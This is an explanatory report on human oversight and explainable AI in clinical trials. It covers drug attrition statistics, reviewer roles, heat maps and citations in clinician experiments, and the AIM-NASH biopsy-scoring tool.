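# Human oversight and explainable AI in clinical trials and drug development: where explanations help and where they do not

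## How drug trials are decided, why they fail, and where people and explanations come in

A clinical trial tests a medicine in people under a written plan, the protocol. The protocol sets the eligibility criteria (the conditions a person must meet to enter), the treatment each participant receives, and the endpoint, which is the outcome used to judge whether the treatment works. Hospitals and sponsors, the companies or institutions responsible for trials, now use artificial intelligence (AI) to search medical records for possible participants, score tissue samples, or forecast whether a trial will succeed. Developers mostly present such software as decision support with a human in the loop, meaning that a person must review, accept or change an output before it takes effect. Many systems also give the user an explanation, which can be any account of why the system produced its output. How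 much protection the person and the explanation provide depends on which decision the software supports and what the person can see.

### Three phases and their success rates

A new drug normally passes through three phases of trials. Phase I tests it in a small group, traditionally healthy volunteers, to find out which doses people tolerate. Phase II tests it in patients with the disease to look for signs that it works. Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group, and usually provides the main evidence that a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration uses to approve or refuse the drug. After each phase, the sponsor decides whether to continue.

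Most drugs that enter clinical trials are not approved. For *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024), the commercial data firm Citeline followed 10,954 development programmes between 2014 and 2023, counting each pairing of a drug with a disease as one programme. The success rate was 47.3% in phase I, 28.0% in phase II and 55.0% in phase III, and regulators approved 91.8% of the applications that followed. Multiplying the four rates gives 6.7%, or about one approval for every fifteen programmes that enter phase I.

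The same series of analyses put the overall figure at 10.4% in 2014. Part of the fall since then is because companies increasingly enrol patients in phase I and measure early signs of efficacy, so they can abandon a weak drug before paying for larger trials. The phase I success rate fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in 2021–23. This change cannot explain all of the overall fall, because Citeline found declines in phases II and III as well. Industry-wide success rates were the same in 2025 as the year before, according to Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reported that trials took longer and that the gaps between trials grew by three months.

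Drugs have also failed at high rates for decades. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, pooled published figures going back to 1963 and found that between about 80% and 91% of drugs entering phase I never reached the market.

### Why drugs fail and why trials stop

Published figures for the share of failures due to each cause differ widely, mainly because some count failed drugs and others count stopped trials. The detailed figures for failed drugs are more than a decade old. *Phase II failures*, an analysis by Thomson Reuters, covered 108 drugs that failed in phase II between 2008 and 2010, 87 of them with a stated reason. Its sequel, *Phase II and Phase III attrition rates 2011-2012*, covered 148 failures between phase II and the application for approval, 105 with a stated reason. For stopped trials, the trade publication Clinical Trials Arena used public records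 to classify the reasons sponsors terminated studies between 2010 and 2021.

| Cause | Failed drugs, phase II, 2008–2010 (*Phase II failures*) | Failed drugs, phase II to application, 2011–2012 (*Phase II and Phase III attrition rates 2011-2012*) | Terminated trials, 2010–2021 (Clinical Trials Arena) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of efficacy | 51% | 56% | 7.3% |
| Toxicity or other safety problem | 19% | 28% | 3.9% |
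| Too few participants | – | – | 25.4% |
| Strategic, business or financial | 29% | at most 16% | 7.0% |

Lack of efficacy is the main reason for failure in the drug columns but rarely appears in the trial column. The trial column counts only terminated trials, which stop enrolling early and will not restart. It therefore excludes a trial that runs to its planned end and finds no benefit, even though the drug has failed. A trial may also close because it has too few participants while testing of the drug continues in another study.

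The trial figures also depend on what sponsors choose to disclose. The reasons on ClinicalTrials.gov, the main US registry, are free text entered when a trial stops, according to the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), whose researchers classified 28,842 of them by machine. Clinical Trials Arena found no specific reason for 24.1% of terminated trials. *Discontinued and Suspended clinical trials in 2024*, from another database, AdisInsight, ranks the reasons differently. It attributes 226 of the trials stopped between January and July to strategic decisions and 65 to failure to show efficacy or safety. "Strategic" is a vague term that a sponsor may use for a drug whose early results were merely disappointing. The safest statement is the broad one by Filipova and colleagues, who attribute 77% of clinical failures to biology (efficacy, toxicity, or how the body handles the drug). However,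 several of them work for groups that campaign against animal testing, and the remaining 23% includes undisclosed reasons.

Slow enrolment is the cause of failure that software could most obviously address. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* (Knapen, van Kruchten and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that slow recruitment ends 20–40% of cancer trials early. A tool can help by finding eligible patients faster or by showing that a criterion excludes people for no good reason. Toxicity is harder to address. A model can estimate from a compound's chemistry whether it is likely to do harm, and stricter criteria can keep vulnerable patients out, but neither makes the drug safer. Software can do little about most commercial failures. Better screening does not help if a competitor gets to market first, though a good forecast might have kept the sponsor from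 starting.

A trial can fail for lack of efficacy either because the drug does not work or because the trial misses a real benefit. If the drug does not work, no way of choosing patients or scoring results will help, and the most a prediction tool can do is stop the trial from being run. The risk of missing a real benefit depends on statistical power, the chance that a trial detects a treatment effect of a given size if the effect is real. Suppose 30% of patients improve on placebo and 50% on the drug. Under the usual statistical standard, which accepts a false positive in one in twenty trials of ineffective drugs, a trial with 50 patients in each group has a power of about 53%. With 100 in each group, the power is about 83%. If whoever scores the endpoint misclassifies 10% of the patients who improved and 10% of those who did not, in both groups, the apparent rates become 34% and 50%, and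 the power of the larger trial drops to about 63%. Faster recruitment, more accurate scoring and better statistical analysis can all reduce the risk of missing a real benefit. So can enrichment, which means restricting a trial to patients thought more likely to show an effect.

Research has not followed the causes of trial failure very closely. In *A Scoping Review of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Clinical Trial Risk Assessment*, Teodoro, Naderi and colleagues (2025) found 142 studies of AI models that predict trial risks. Of these, 55 dealt with safety, 46 with efficacy and 45 with operations (a few dealt with more than one). Most of the operational models forecast approval or passage to the next phase. Only nine addressed anything else, such as enrolment, duration or the choice of sites. That count does not include models that match patients to trials.

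### The decisions that AI now supports

Work on a trial begins with its eligibility criteria. Software can help draft them from earlier protocols, or use hospital records to estimate what would happen if the sponsor relaxed one. It can also help enrich a trial with patients who are more likely to benefit from the treatment. *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* (Aggarwal and Bhatt, 2026) reports that Oikonomou and colleagues simulated enrichment using data from two completed trials, one on blood pressure and one on stroke. The simulated trials gave more weight to patients predicted to benefit and needed 14–18% fewer participants.

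Once the criteria are set, staff must find people who meet them. Prescreening means checking medical records against the criteria before anyone approaches the patient. Much of the relevant information is in free-text notes that a simple database query cannot search. In a meta-analysis of ten studies with more than 50,000 patients, AI tools were more than 80% accurate when judged against human screening. Knapen and colleagues, who cite the meta-analysis, add that the effect on actual recruitment remains understudied.

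During and after the trial, AI can score endpoints, for instance by grading a biopsy or deciding whether a hospital stay was due to heart failure. Statisticians can use a model's forecast of each patient's outcome to make the comparison between groups more precise. The sponsor can also use a forecast of the trial's success or the drug's approval to help decide whether to proceed.

These decisions differ in how soon anyone can discover a mistake. A second pathologist can re-read a biopsy the same afternoon, and a nurse can check a patient's record for the diagnosis. A forecast that a trial will fail takes years to check, and if the sponsor believes it and cancels the trial, nobody will know whether it was right. Human review is therefore a much stronger safeguard in the first two cases than for the forecast, whatever the software displays.

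### Four roles for the human

Sensitivity and specificity describe the errors that a reviewer has to catch. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a screening tool finds, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves out. Suppose a tool screens 100 patient records, 20 of them from people who meet a trial's criteria. If it picks out 18 of those 20 and correctly leaves out 72 of the other 80, its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. Its list then has 26 names, including 8 people who do not qualify, and is missing 2 who do.

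Real figures are in this range. RECTIFIER, a language-model system that reads clinical notes for a heart failure trial, had a sensitivity of 92.3% and a specificity of 93.9%, against 90.1% and 83.6% for trained study staff, according to Aggarwal and Bhatt. At those rates, staff would wrongly pass about 13 of the 80 unqualified people above, and the system would pass about 5. Human reviewers are therefore not necessarily more accurate than the system, and the value of combining the two depends on whether they make different mistakes.

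The most demanding arrangement requires a person to approve every output, including rejections. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) describes a version for safety monitoring, in which a researcher approves, modifies or rejects each of the AI's risk predictions about trial participants. Reviewing every output can in principle catch both wrong inclusions and wrong exclusions, but it is vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Someone who has agreed with the software many times in a row may not read the next record carefully. Researchers have measured how far clinicians follow deliberately flawed models.

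Often the person checks only what the AI flags. Study staff get the list of 26 names, open those records and strike out the eight wrong ones. They never see the other 74 records, so they do not find the two patients the tool missed. This kind of review can push specificity close to 100%, but it cannot raise sensitivity above the tool's own 90%. That is tolerable in recruitment if enough candidates remain, but it is a serious weakness in safety monitoring, where the unflagged case may be the dangerous one. The term "human-in-the-loop" is used whether or not the person sees the unflagged cases. Kandikatla and Radeljić illustrate it with a researcher who reviews the participants an AI has selected for a trial. If the researcher sees only those participants, they cannot find anyone the AI wrongly left out.

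A person can also review alongside the AI, judging each case before seeing the software's answer. Disagreements then reveal mistakes by either one, and automation bias has less effect because the reviewer has already committed to a view. Errors that both make are not caught. If the reader and the tool each miss two of the 20 eligible patients, together they may find all 20 or miss the same two, and they are likely to miss the same two when the cause is a gap in the record. This approach saves no labour, since the person still reads everything. It also needs a rule for settling disagreements, because a reviewer who can simply switch to the software's answer is back to approving its outputs.

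The largest savings come from giving people only the uncertain cases. In DELIVER, a heart failure trial, a committee of experts classified 1,597 potential endpoint events. A language-processing model working alone agreed with the experts on 83% of them. When the model classified the clear cases and referred the uncertain 16% to human reviewers, agreement rose to 91%, and manual work fell by 84%. According to Aggarwal and Bhatt, the hazard ratio (the rate of the event in the treated group divided by the rate in the control group) was 0.76 with one method and 0.77 with the other. That is encouraging, but the remaining 9% is still roughly 140 events. In most of those cases, the model's score must have been too high for them to be referred, so no reviewer could correct the mistake. The treatment estimate probably held because the mistakes fell on both groups about equally. If they had fallen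 mainly on one group, the estimate would have shifted, and the referral rule would not have detected it.

It can be hard to tell which of these roles a study used. Woolley, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Categorising Human-AI Interactions in Clinical Trials*, had two human reviewers and six language models classify 15 registered trials of AI in health care. Their combined classification was that in 13 of the trials, the AI gave its output first and a person then decided. Agreement was lowest on whether a human had made a judgment before seeing the AI's answer and on whether a human supervised an AI that acted by itself. Registry entries often omit these details, and without them a reader cannot tell which errors the human could have caught.

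### Three kinds of explanation

Highlighted evidence shows which part of the input supports the output. In a liver disease trial, software that scores a biopsy can colour the tissue it has classified as fat or inflammation, and a pathologist can look at those areas and disagree. This is the easiest kind of explanation to check, because the reviewer needs only the image and ordinary professional skill. But the colouring draws attention to the marked areas, and a pathologist who looks only there will miss anything the software overlooked.

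Ranked inputs list the factors that weighed most in a prediction. In one machine-learning model of drug approval described by Knapen and colleagues, the key predictors were earlier trial outcomes, the sponsor's history and prior approvals. Given one drug that won approval and one that did not, the model scores the approved drug higher about 80% of the time. The list is informative for a manager deciding whether to fund phase III, but two of those factors describe track records rather than the drug's biology. The factors are also ranked across thousands of drugs, so the ranking doesn't explain why a particular drug got a low score.

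Some systems explain their output with a written rationale. AutoTrial, which uses a language model to draft eligibility criteria, gives a step-by-step rationale with each draft. Its developers tested it on more than 70,000 trials, and Knapen and colleagues report that the criteria were fluent, coherent and clinically accurate. This doesn't show that the rationales are accurate, because a good criterion can come with a rationale that has little to do with how the model arrived at it.

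Every kind of explanation raises the same doubt about whether it is faithful, meaning that it names what actually drove the output, or only sounds plausible. The question rarely arises with a simple scoring formula, because anyone can read the weights. Nobody can read the workings of a large neural network directly, so developers rely on post-hoc explanations, which are produced after the fact. One test of faithfulness is to change the factor that the explanation names. If a system rejects a patient "because of poor kidney function" and still rejects the same patient after someone replaces the kidney result with a normal one, the stated reason was at best incomplete. A trial nurse with one record on the screen normally sees only the original answer. The nurse can check whether the kidney result is in the record and whether the protocol excludes it, which is enough to confirm or overturn this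 decision but not to learn how the system will treat the next patient.

An explanation also helps only with outputs that somebody reads. If staff see only the flagged names, they won't read the system's reasons for leaving out the two eligible patients, even if it recorded a clear reason for each.

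## What explanations do to clinicians' judgement: experiments with deliberately flawed models

An explanation protects patients only if the person reading it can tell when the AI is wrong. Researchers can test this by building a model with a known flaw, showing clinicians its predictions with and without an explanation that exposes the flaw, and measuring how often the clinicians are misled. Jabbour and colleagues did this with 457 US hospital clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023).

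### The Jabbour experiment

The participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states, who completed an online survey between April 2022 and January 2023. Each read nine short written cases (vignettes) about patients with acute respiratory failure, when the lungs suddenly cannot supply the blood with enough oxygen or remove enough carbon dioxide. After reading the symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray, the clinician judged separately whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, a news outlet for hospital physicians, two vignettes came without AI to establish a baseline, six with AI predictions, and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

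The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see the AI's predictions alone and 226 to see them with a heat map, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the X-ray that most affected the prediction. Some predictions came from reasonably accurate models and others from models the team had deliberately biased. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that gave patients aged 80 or older a high likelihood of pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, rather than the lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the flaw to be obvious and had expected clinicians to notice it and disregard the prediction.

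Without AI, the clinicians were right in 73% of their judgements. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models reduced accuracy to about 62%, and the heat maps raised it only to about 64%. The trade publication Healthcare Dive reports that the difference was 2.3 points and not statistically significant. Clinicians who ignored the AI would have stayed at 73%. Most of the loss was in specificity, meaning clinicians accepted diagnoses the patients did not have.

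The 9.1-point drop is easy to misread without the larger drop among clinicians who saw no explanation. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), which argues for verifying AI systems instead of explaining them, cites the first figure without the second in a passage on the counterproductive effects of transparency. The experiment shows that heat maps did not undo the harm from the flawed model, but it does not show that they added to it.

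The heat maps in this study were also faithful in that they marked the age-related features the biased model relied on. They showed clinicians that the model had a poor basis for its diagnoses, but the clinicians mostly did not act on this. One possible cause is that nearly 67% of them did not know that AI models could be systematically biased, so bright colour over a collarbone may have meant little to them. Training might help. The participants were also younger than average and were answering an online survey, where a wrong diagnosis harms nobody.

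### What heat maps and rankings leave out

Grad-CAM is a common method for making heat maps. The last image-processing layer of a neural network contains many detectors, each with a coarse grid of responses to different parts of the image, often only 7 by 7 cells. Grad-CAM calculates how much a small rise in each detector's response would raise the score for, say, pneumonia. It weights each grid by that amount, adds the grids and stretches the result over the X-ray.

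This leaves one number for each location and discards what the detectors responded to there. If the lower right lung is bright, the network may have picked up a patch of infection, fluid from a failing heart, or a drain that a doctor had already inserted. Only the infection would support a diagnosis of pneumonia, but the heat map looks the same in all three cases. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2019) gives the example of a dog photograph in which the maps of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute" highlight almost the same area.

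Another problem with ranked lists of inputs is that two sound methods can rank the same inputs differently. Suppose a model adds 2 points to a pneumonia score for each degree of temperature above 37°C, and half a point for each year of age above 60. The patient is 80 and has a temperature of 38°C. One method measures how much the score changes when an input changes slightly. An extra degree adds 2 points and an extra year adds half a point, so temperature ranks first. Another measures how much each input adds to the score compared with a reference patient. Compared with a 60-year-old with a normal temperature, the patient gets 2 more points for temperature and 10 more for age, so age ranks first. If the reference patient is 78 with a normal temperature, age adds only 1 point and temperature ranks first again.

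All three rankings are correct descriptions of the same formula. In a neural network, the inputs also interact. If either of two findings is enough to trigger an alarm and the patient has both, removing one at a time changes nothing, so a method that does this scores both at zero. Shapley values average each input's contribution over every order of adding the inputs. They would divide the credit between the two findings, but they also depend on the choice of reference. A clinician who sees one list usually cannot tell how the software produced it. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* warns that heat maps, feature attributions and written rationales can all make a system seem more interpretable than it is.

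### Experiments since 2023

Some later studies used explanations that state what the model found as well as where. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 magnified images of melanomas and harmless moles. The dermatologists first saw the images with only the classifier's diagnosis, and in a second phase saw them with an explanation that named a recognised visual characteristic and marked its location. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Thirty-four dermatologists did better with the explanation, 20 did worse and 22 did the same.

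The gain is real but small, and part of it may come from seeing the images a second time. The researchers think this unlikely, since doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before. The gain was not significant among the 25 participants tested with a dedicated eye-tracking device. The classifier had no planted flaw, so the result is best compared with the top row of the table above, where heat maps added 1.5 points to the benefit of an accurate model.

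Eye tracking showed that, with explanations on screen, the dermatologists' gaze settled on an image an average of 22.7 times when they disagreed with the classifier and 16.7 times when they agreed. This is sensible, but it means that mistakes shared by the doctor and the classifier get less scrutiny.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) separates the effect of explanations when AI advice is right from their effect when it is wrong. When the AI was right, written explanations raised the share of participants' decisions that followed it from 69.9% to 74.6%. When it was wrong, participants correctly overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. According to the paper, these results are not evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

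If explanations make clinicians more willing to accept AI advice, whether good or bad, average accuracy can still rise, provided the AI is usually right. Taken at face value, those figures imply that with an AI that is right in 80 of 100 cases, clinicians would gain about 3.8 correct decisions from the explanations and lose about 0.5. If the AI were right in only 20 cases, they would gain about 0.9 and lose about 1.8. A study that reports only average accuracy with a good model therefore cannot show whether the explanations made anyone better at spotting errors. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) similarly concludes from the clinical literature that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily improving their ability to separate good advice from bad.

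Explanations can also change how clinicians feel about a decision without changing the decision. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested AICare, a system that charts a patient's risk over time, lists the most influential factors and adds a recommendation written by a language model. The 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians who used it reported less mental effort and more confidence, while their accuracy stayed about the same. The sample was too small to rule out a modest change in accuracy, but greater confidence is a doubtful benefit if accuracy doesn't improve.

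### Junior and senior users

Many proposals for human oversight assume that experienced reviewers will catch what junior ones miss, and some studies support this. In dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues, described in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, explanations written by language models increased automation bias among lay participants, while experienced physicians were more resistant to incorrect advice.

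*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites work by Jussupow and colleagues in which wrong advice misled novices more easily, but experienced radiologists more often ignored correct advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. Experts may also benefit less from explanations. According to *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), Gaube and colleagues found in 2023 that less experienced clinicians benefited most and experts did not benefit significantly.

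Other studies find little or no difference by experience. In the melanoma experiment, years of experience had almost no correlation with the gain from explanations. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that correct AI advice raised dermatologists' accuracy by 3% and incorrect advice lowered it by 7%. It found no significant difference in overall improvement between dermatologists with more than five years' experience and those with less.

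Part of the conflict comes from how researchers define experience. An earlier melanoma study by Chanda's group measured it by how regularly dermatologists used the magnifying instrument, and found that the more experienced gained more. The 2025 study counted years in the profession and found no such effect. Averages can also hide opposite errors, since a junior doctor who accepts too much of a model's advice may get the same score as a senior one who rejects too much. Zhu and colleagues found that junior clinicians used AICare to structure their analysis, while senior ones opened more of the underlying data to challenge its reasoning and tended to take slightly longer, although accuracy did not change.

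### How well clinicians and AI work together

Broader research covers AI assistance with or without explanations. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (Qian, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. The AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but clinicians and AI together outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* that clinicians assisted by a language model did not always do better than the model alone.

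When clinicians working with an AI are less accurate than the AI alone, their overrides have introduced more errors than they have corrected. Keeping the clinicians involved may still be justified, for instance if the few errors they catch are the most dangerous ones, but the sponsor would have to show this with evidence other than average accuracy.

Liu and colleagues also found that simultaneous review, in which clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment, did better than a sequential hand-off from one to the other. The result supports active human involvement more than it supports any one procedure, because simultaneous review is not quite the same as making clinicians commit to a judgement before they see the AI's answer.

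Most of these experiments are short. Jabbour's participants saw six cases with AI in one sitting, whereas someone who uses a tool every day may grow complacent or learn where it fails. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithm assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in users' behaviour over time. To learn where a tool fails, users also need to find out whether they or the tool was right, but *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* notes that physicians often get no feedback on their diagnoses. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published between 2015 and 2025, found mostly favourable results, but researchers had usually measured short-term performance on a task rather than patient outcomes.

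### Explanation, validation or readable models

Those who consider explanations necessary argue that clinicians are responsible for the decisions they sign and have to justify them to patients, which they cannot do by pointing to a score. Zhu and colleagues cite a warning that clinicians become "liability sinks" when they must answer for errors in a system they have no means of questioning. Qian summarises interviews by Hassan and colleagues in which clinical professionals regarded it as non-negotiable that they could see why a system reached its conclusion and override it. The need may be greatest in poorer countries. *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* points out that doctors there often have no confirmatory test or specialist to consult, so the explanation is one of the few things they can weigh.

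Explanations can also expose flaws that don't show up in accuracy figures. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model by Deasy and colleagues that predicted deaths in intensive care from a very large number of recorded variables. Inspection showed that one of its strong predictors was a visit from a priest. The model could score well at a hospital where staff call a priest for dying patients but fail at one with different customs.

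The argument from responsibility still stands after these experiments, but they cast doubt on the idea that an explanation lets a clinician meet that responsibility. Clinicians' own views are a poor guide to how AI advice affects them, because they may express scepticism about the advice and still follow it, as Gaube and colleagues documented in 2021. The priest example also involves a different reader, someone who found the flaw by studying the model as a whole rather than by treating one patient. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* recommends this kind of analysis, in which an auditor compares the inputs that contributed most to a model's correct predictions with those that contributed most to its mistakes. That takes many cases with known outcomes, which a clinician at the bedside does not have.

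The case for relying on validation (testing a model's outputs against known answers on data it was not built from) is that medicine already works this way. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and still cannot fully explain how lithium works. Medicine has also adopted treatments because the theory behind them was convincing, and trials later showed that they were useless or harmful. On this view, a convincing explanation cannot replace evidence that something works. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, add that current methods cannot reliably explain an individual decision. A clinician shown a heat map has to guess what the model found in the bright area, and is likely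 to assume it was what they would have looked for themselves. They recommend thorough validation, with explanations reserved for developers and auditors.

*From Algorithm to Bedside* lists seven questions for clinicians to ask before trusting an AI tool, including whether the developers studied similar patients and what happens when the model is wrong. The list doesn't include asking for an explanation. Jabbour also called for careful validation to find biased models before hospitals use them.

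Validation is not enough on its own, for two reasons. First, the test hospital may share the quirk that the model depends on, as with the priest, so the model passes anyway. Second, validation measures how well a model performs across a group. If a tool is right for 90% of patients, the reviewer still does not know whether the patient on the screen is one of the other 10%. Having the software refer doubtful cases to a human, as in the heart failure trial DELIVER, does not catch the mistakes the model makes with high confidence.

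One compromise is to base the requirement for explanations on risk. *AI agents in Alzheimer's disease management* cites a systematic review which concluded that low-risk screening can tolerate an accurate but opaque model, while high-risk interventions demand an interpretable justification. But the clinicians in Jabbour's study were diagnosing respiratory failure, one of the most serious conditions in hospital medicine, and explanations did not protect them from the model's errors. Safeguards are more necessary when the stakes are higher, but that does not make explanations more effective.

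Rudin rejects post-hoc explanations and argues for models that people can read directly, such as short scoring systems or lists of rules. Her main argument is that if an explanation matched the original model in every case, it would be equivalent to that model and nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and the user cannot tell where. She also disputes that readable models are less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful variables such as age or blood pressure. A few rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in US courts.

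Images and free text are harder, because a single pixel or word means little by itself. One approach is a concept-bottleneck model, which first detects features that experts recognise and then bases its diagnosis on them. The classifier in the 2025 melanoma study adapts this idea, and its accuracy partly supports Rudin. Its balanced accuracy was 86.5% on images from the original sources, against 83.6% for a standard network, and the two were level at about 77% on images from a separate clinic. But Chanda and colleagues reached this accuracy by loosening the design. Their earlier version could learn only from images that dermatologists had annotated, and did not generalise well enough. The new one has a separate output for the diagnosis, which also learns from unannotated images. The diagnosis therefore no longer has to follow from the characteristics shown to the doctor, so they may not faithfully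 explain it.

People can also miss mistakes in a model they can read. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) had people estimate apartment prices with the help of a simple formula. Those who could see how the formula worked were worse at noticing when it was badly wrong, apparently because the extra detail distracted them. Readable models are still the best choice where they perform as well as opaque ones, because an auditor can find a bad rule by reading the model. The evidence that they help a reviewer with a single case is much weaker.

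### Explanations that make an answer cheaper to check

To explain the disappointing results, Fok and Weld (2024) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer, and that most explanations do not. A route drawn through a maze does help, because finding the route is slow but anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested people on mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* and found that explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers when the task was hard and the explanation made checking easier.

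The hypothesis fits much of the evidence on heat maps. A bright patch on an X-ray shows the clinician where to look but does not make it easier to decide whether the patch is pneumonia. The hypothesis fits Jabbour's biased model less well. A heat map showing that the model relied on bone is a good reason to ignore the model, even though it does not show whether the patient has pneumonia. Ignoring the model would have returned the clinicians to their baseline accuracy.

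*Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes two ways of reducing over-reliance: helping users understand the AI system, and encouraging them to consider the evidence for themselves. Citations are an example of the second, and should be close to ideal for checking because the clinician can read the source. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested citations with CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and textbooks and answers with links to the passages it used. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and cited passages, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own.

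Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and turned 23 right answers into wrong ones. The next table covers the decisions in which either the physician or CORA was right at first and the other was wrong.

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right: physician adopted its answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
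| CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The right-hand column supports the checking hypothesis, at least for wrong answers. When physicians read the passages and found no support, they almost always resisted CORA's mistakes. Their ratings also tracked CORA's accuracy, which was 92.9% on the questions where most raters found a supportive citation and 65.8% on the others.

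The left-hand column is the main evidence against the hypothesis. In 15 of 23 cases, physicians switched from a correct answer to a wrong one after judging that a citation supported it. They did check the citations, but their standard was too low, because no passage can have established a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues suggest that the passages covered the right disease or drug but lacked the fact that would settle the question.

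Those 23 cases are a small sample, and the researchers did not vary the quality of the citations. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have been persuaded by the answer and then read the passage generously. The researchers also barred them from looking anything up, which a doubtful doctor would normally do. Other studies found similar effects, though. The paper cites one in which heat maps made radiologists quicker to defer to both correct and incorrect diagnoses, and another in which even randomly chosen citations raised non-experts' trust.

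Easy checks therefore seem to help when they show whether the answer is right. A line through a maze does this, as does a laboratory value when a protocol sets a numerical limit, but a textbook passage about the right disease often does not. The checks also help only if users carry them out. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* describes research in which people often deferred to wrong suggestions unless the software included "cognitive forcing", features that make users stop and think before accepting a suggestion. For citations, Chanda and colleagues propose software that indicates whether a source proves the answer or only covers the same subject. They also propose an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or are only on the same topic, and with no passages. This would show how much of the misplaced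 trust comes from the citations.

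## Scoring liver biopsies: an AI reading that a pathologist accepts or rejects

In metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH), fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. The disease often accompanies obesity and type 2 diabetes, and can lead to cirrhosis (severe scarring), liver cancer or a transplant. Trials of MASH drugs rely on biopsies, small samples of liver tissue that a pathologist examines and scores. The scores help decide who may enter a trial and, in many trials, whether the drug has worked.

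AIM-NASH, made by the Boston company PathAI, proposes these scores for a pathologist to accept or reject. PathAI (2025) now calls it AIM-MASH AI Assist, because NASH is the older name of the disease. In February 2025 it became the first AI tool that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) qualified for use in trials. In December, FDA (2025) announced that AIM-NASH was also the first AI drug development tool to qualify in the United States. Qualification means that a regulator accepts evidence from the tool for a stated use, so each sponsor does not have to justify that use again. Most of the public evidence on how pathologists work with the tool comes from EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) and from PathAI's written answers to the agency's questions.

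### The scores and why readers disagree

A pathologist gives each biopsy four scores. On a slide with a standard tissue stain, the pathologist scores steatosis (the amount of fat) from 0 to 3, lobular inflammation from 0 to 3, and ballooning (swollen, damaged liver cells) from 0 to 2. These three scores add up to the activity score, from 0 to 8. On a second slide, with a stain that colours scar tissue, the pathologist scores the fibrosis stage from 0 (no scarring) to 4 (cirrhosis).

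Trials in patients without cirrhosis usually admit people with an activity score of at least 4, with at least one point for each component, and fibrosis of stage 2 or 3. One common endpoint is resolution of the disease, which requires a ballooning score of 0 and an inflammation score of 0 or 1, with no worsening of fibrosis. Another is an improvement of at least one fibrosis stage with no worsening of the activity score. A single point can therefore determine whether a patient enters the trial or counts as a success.

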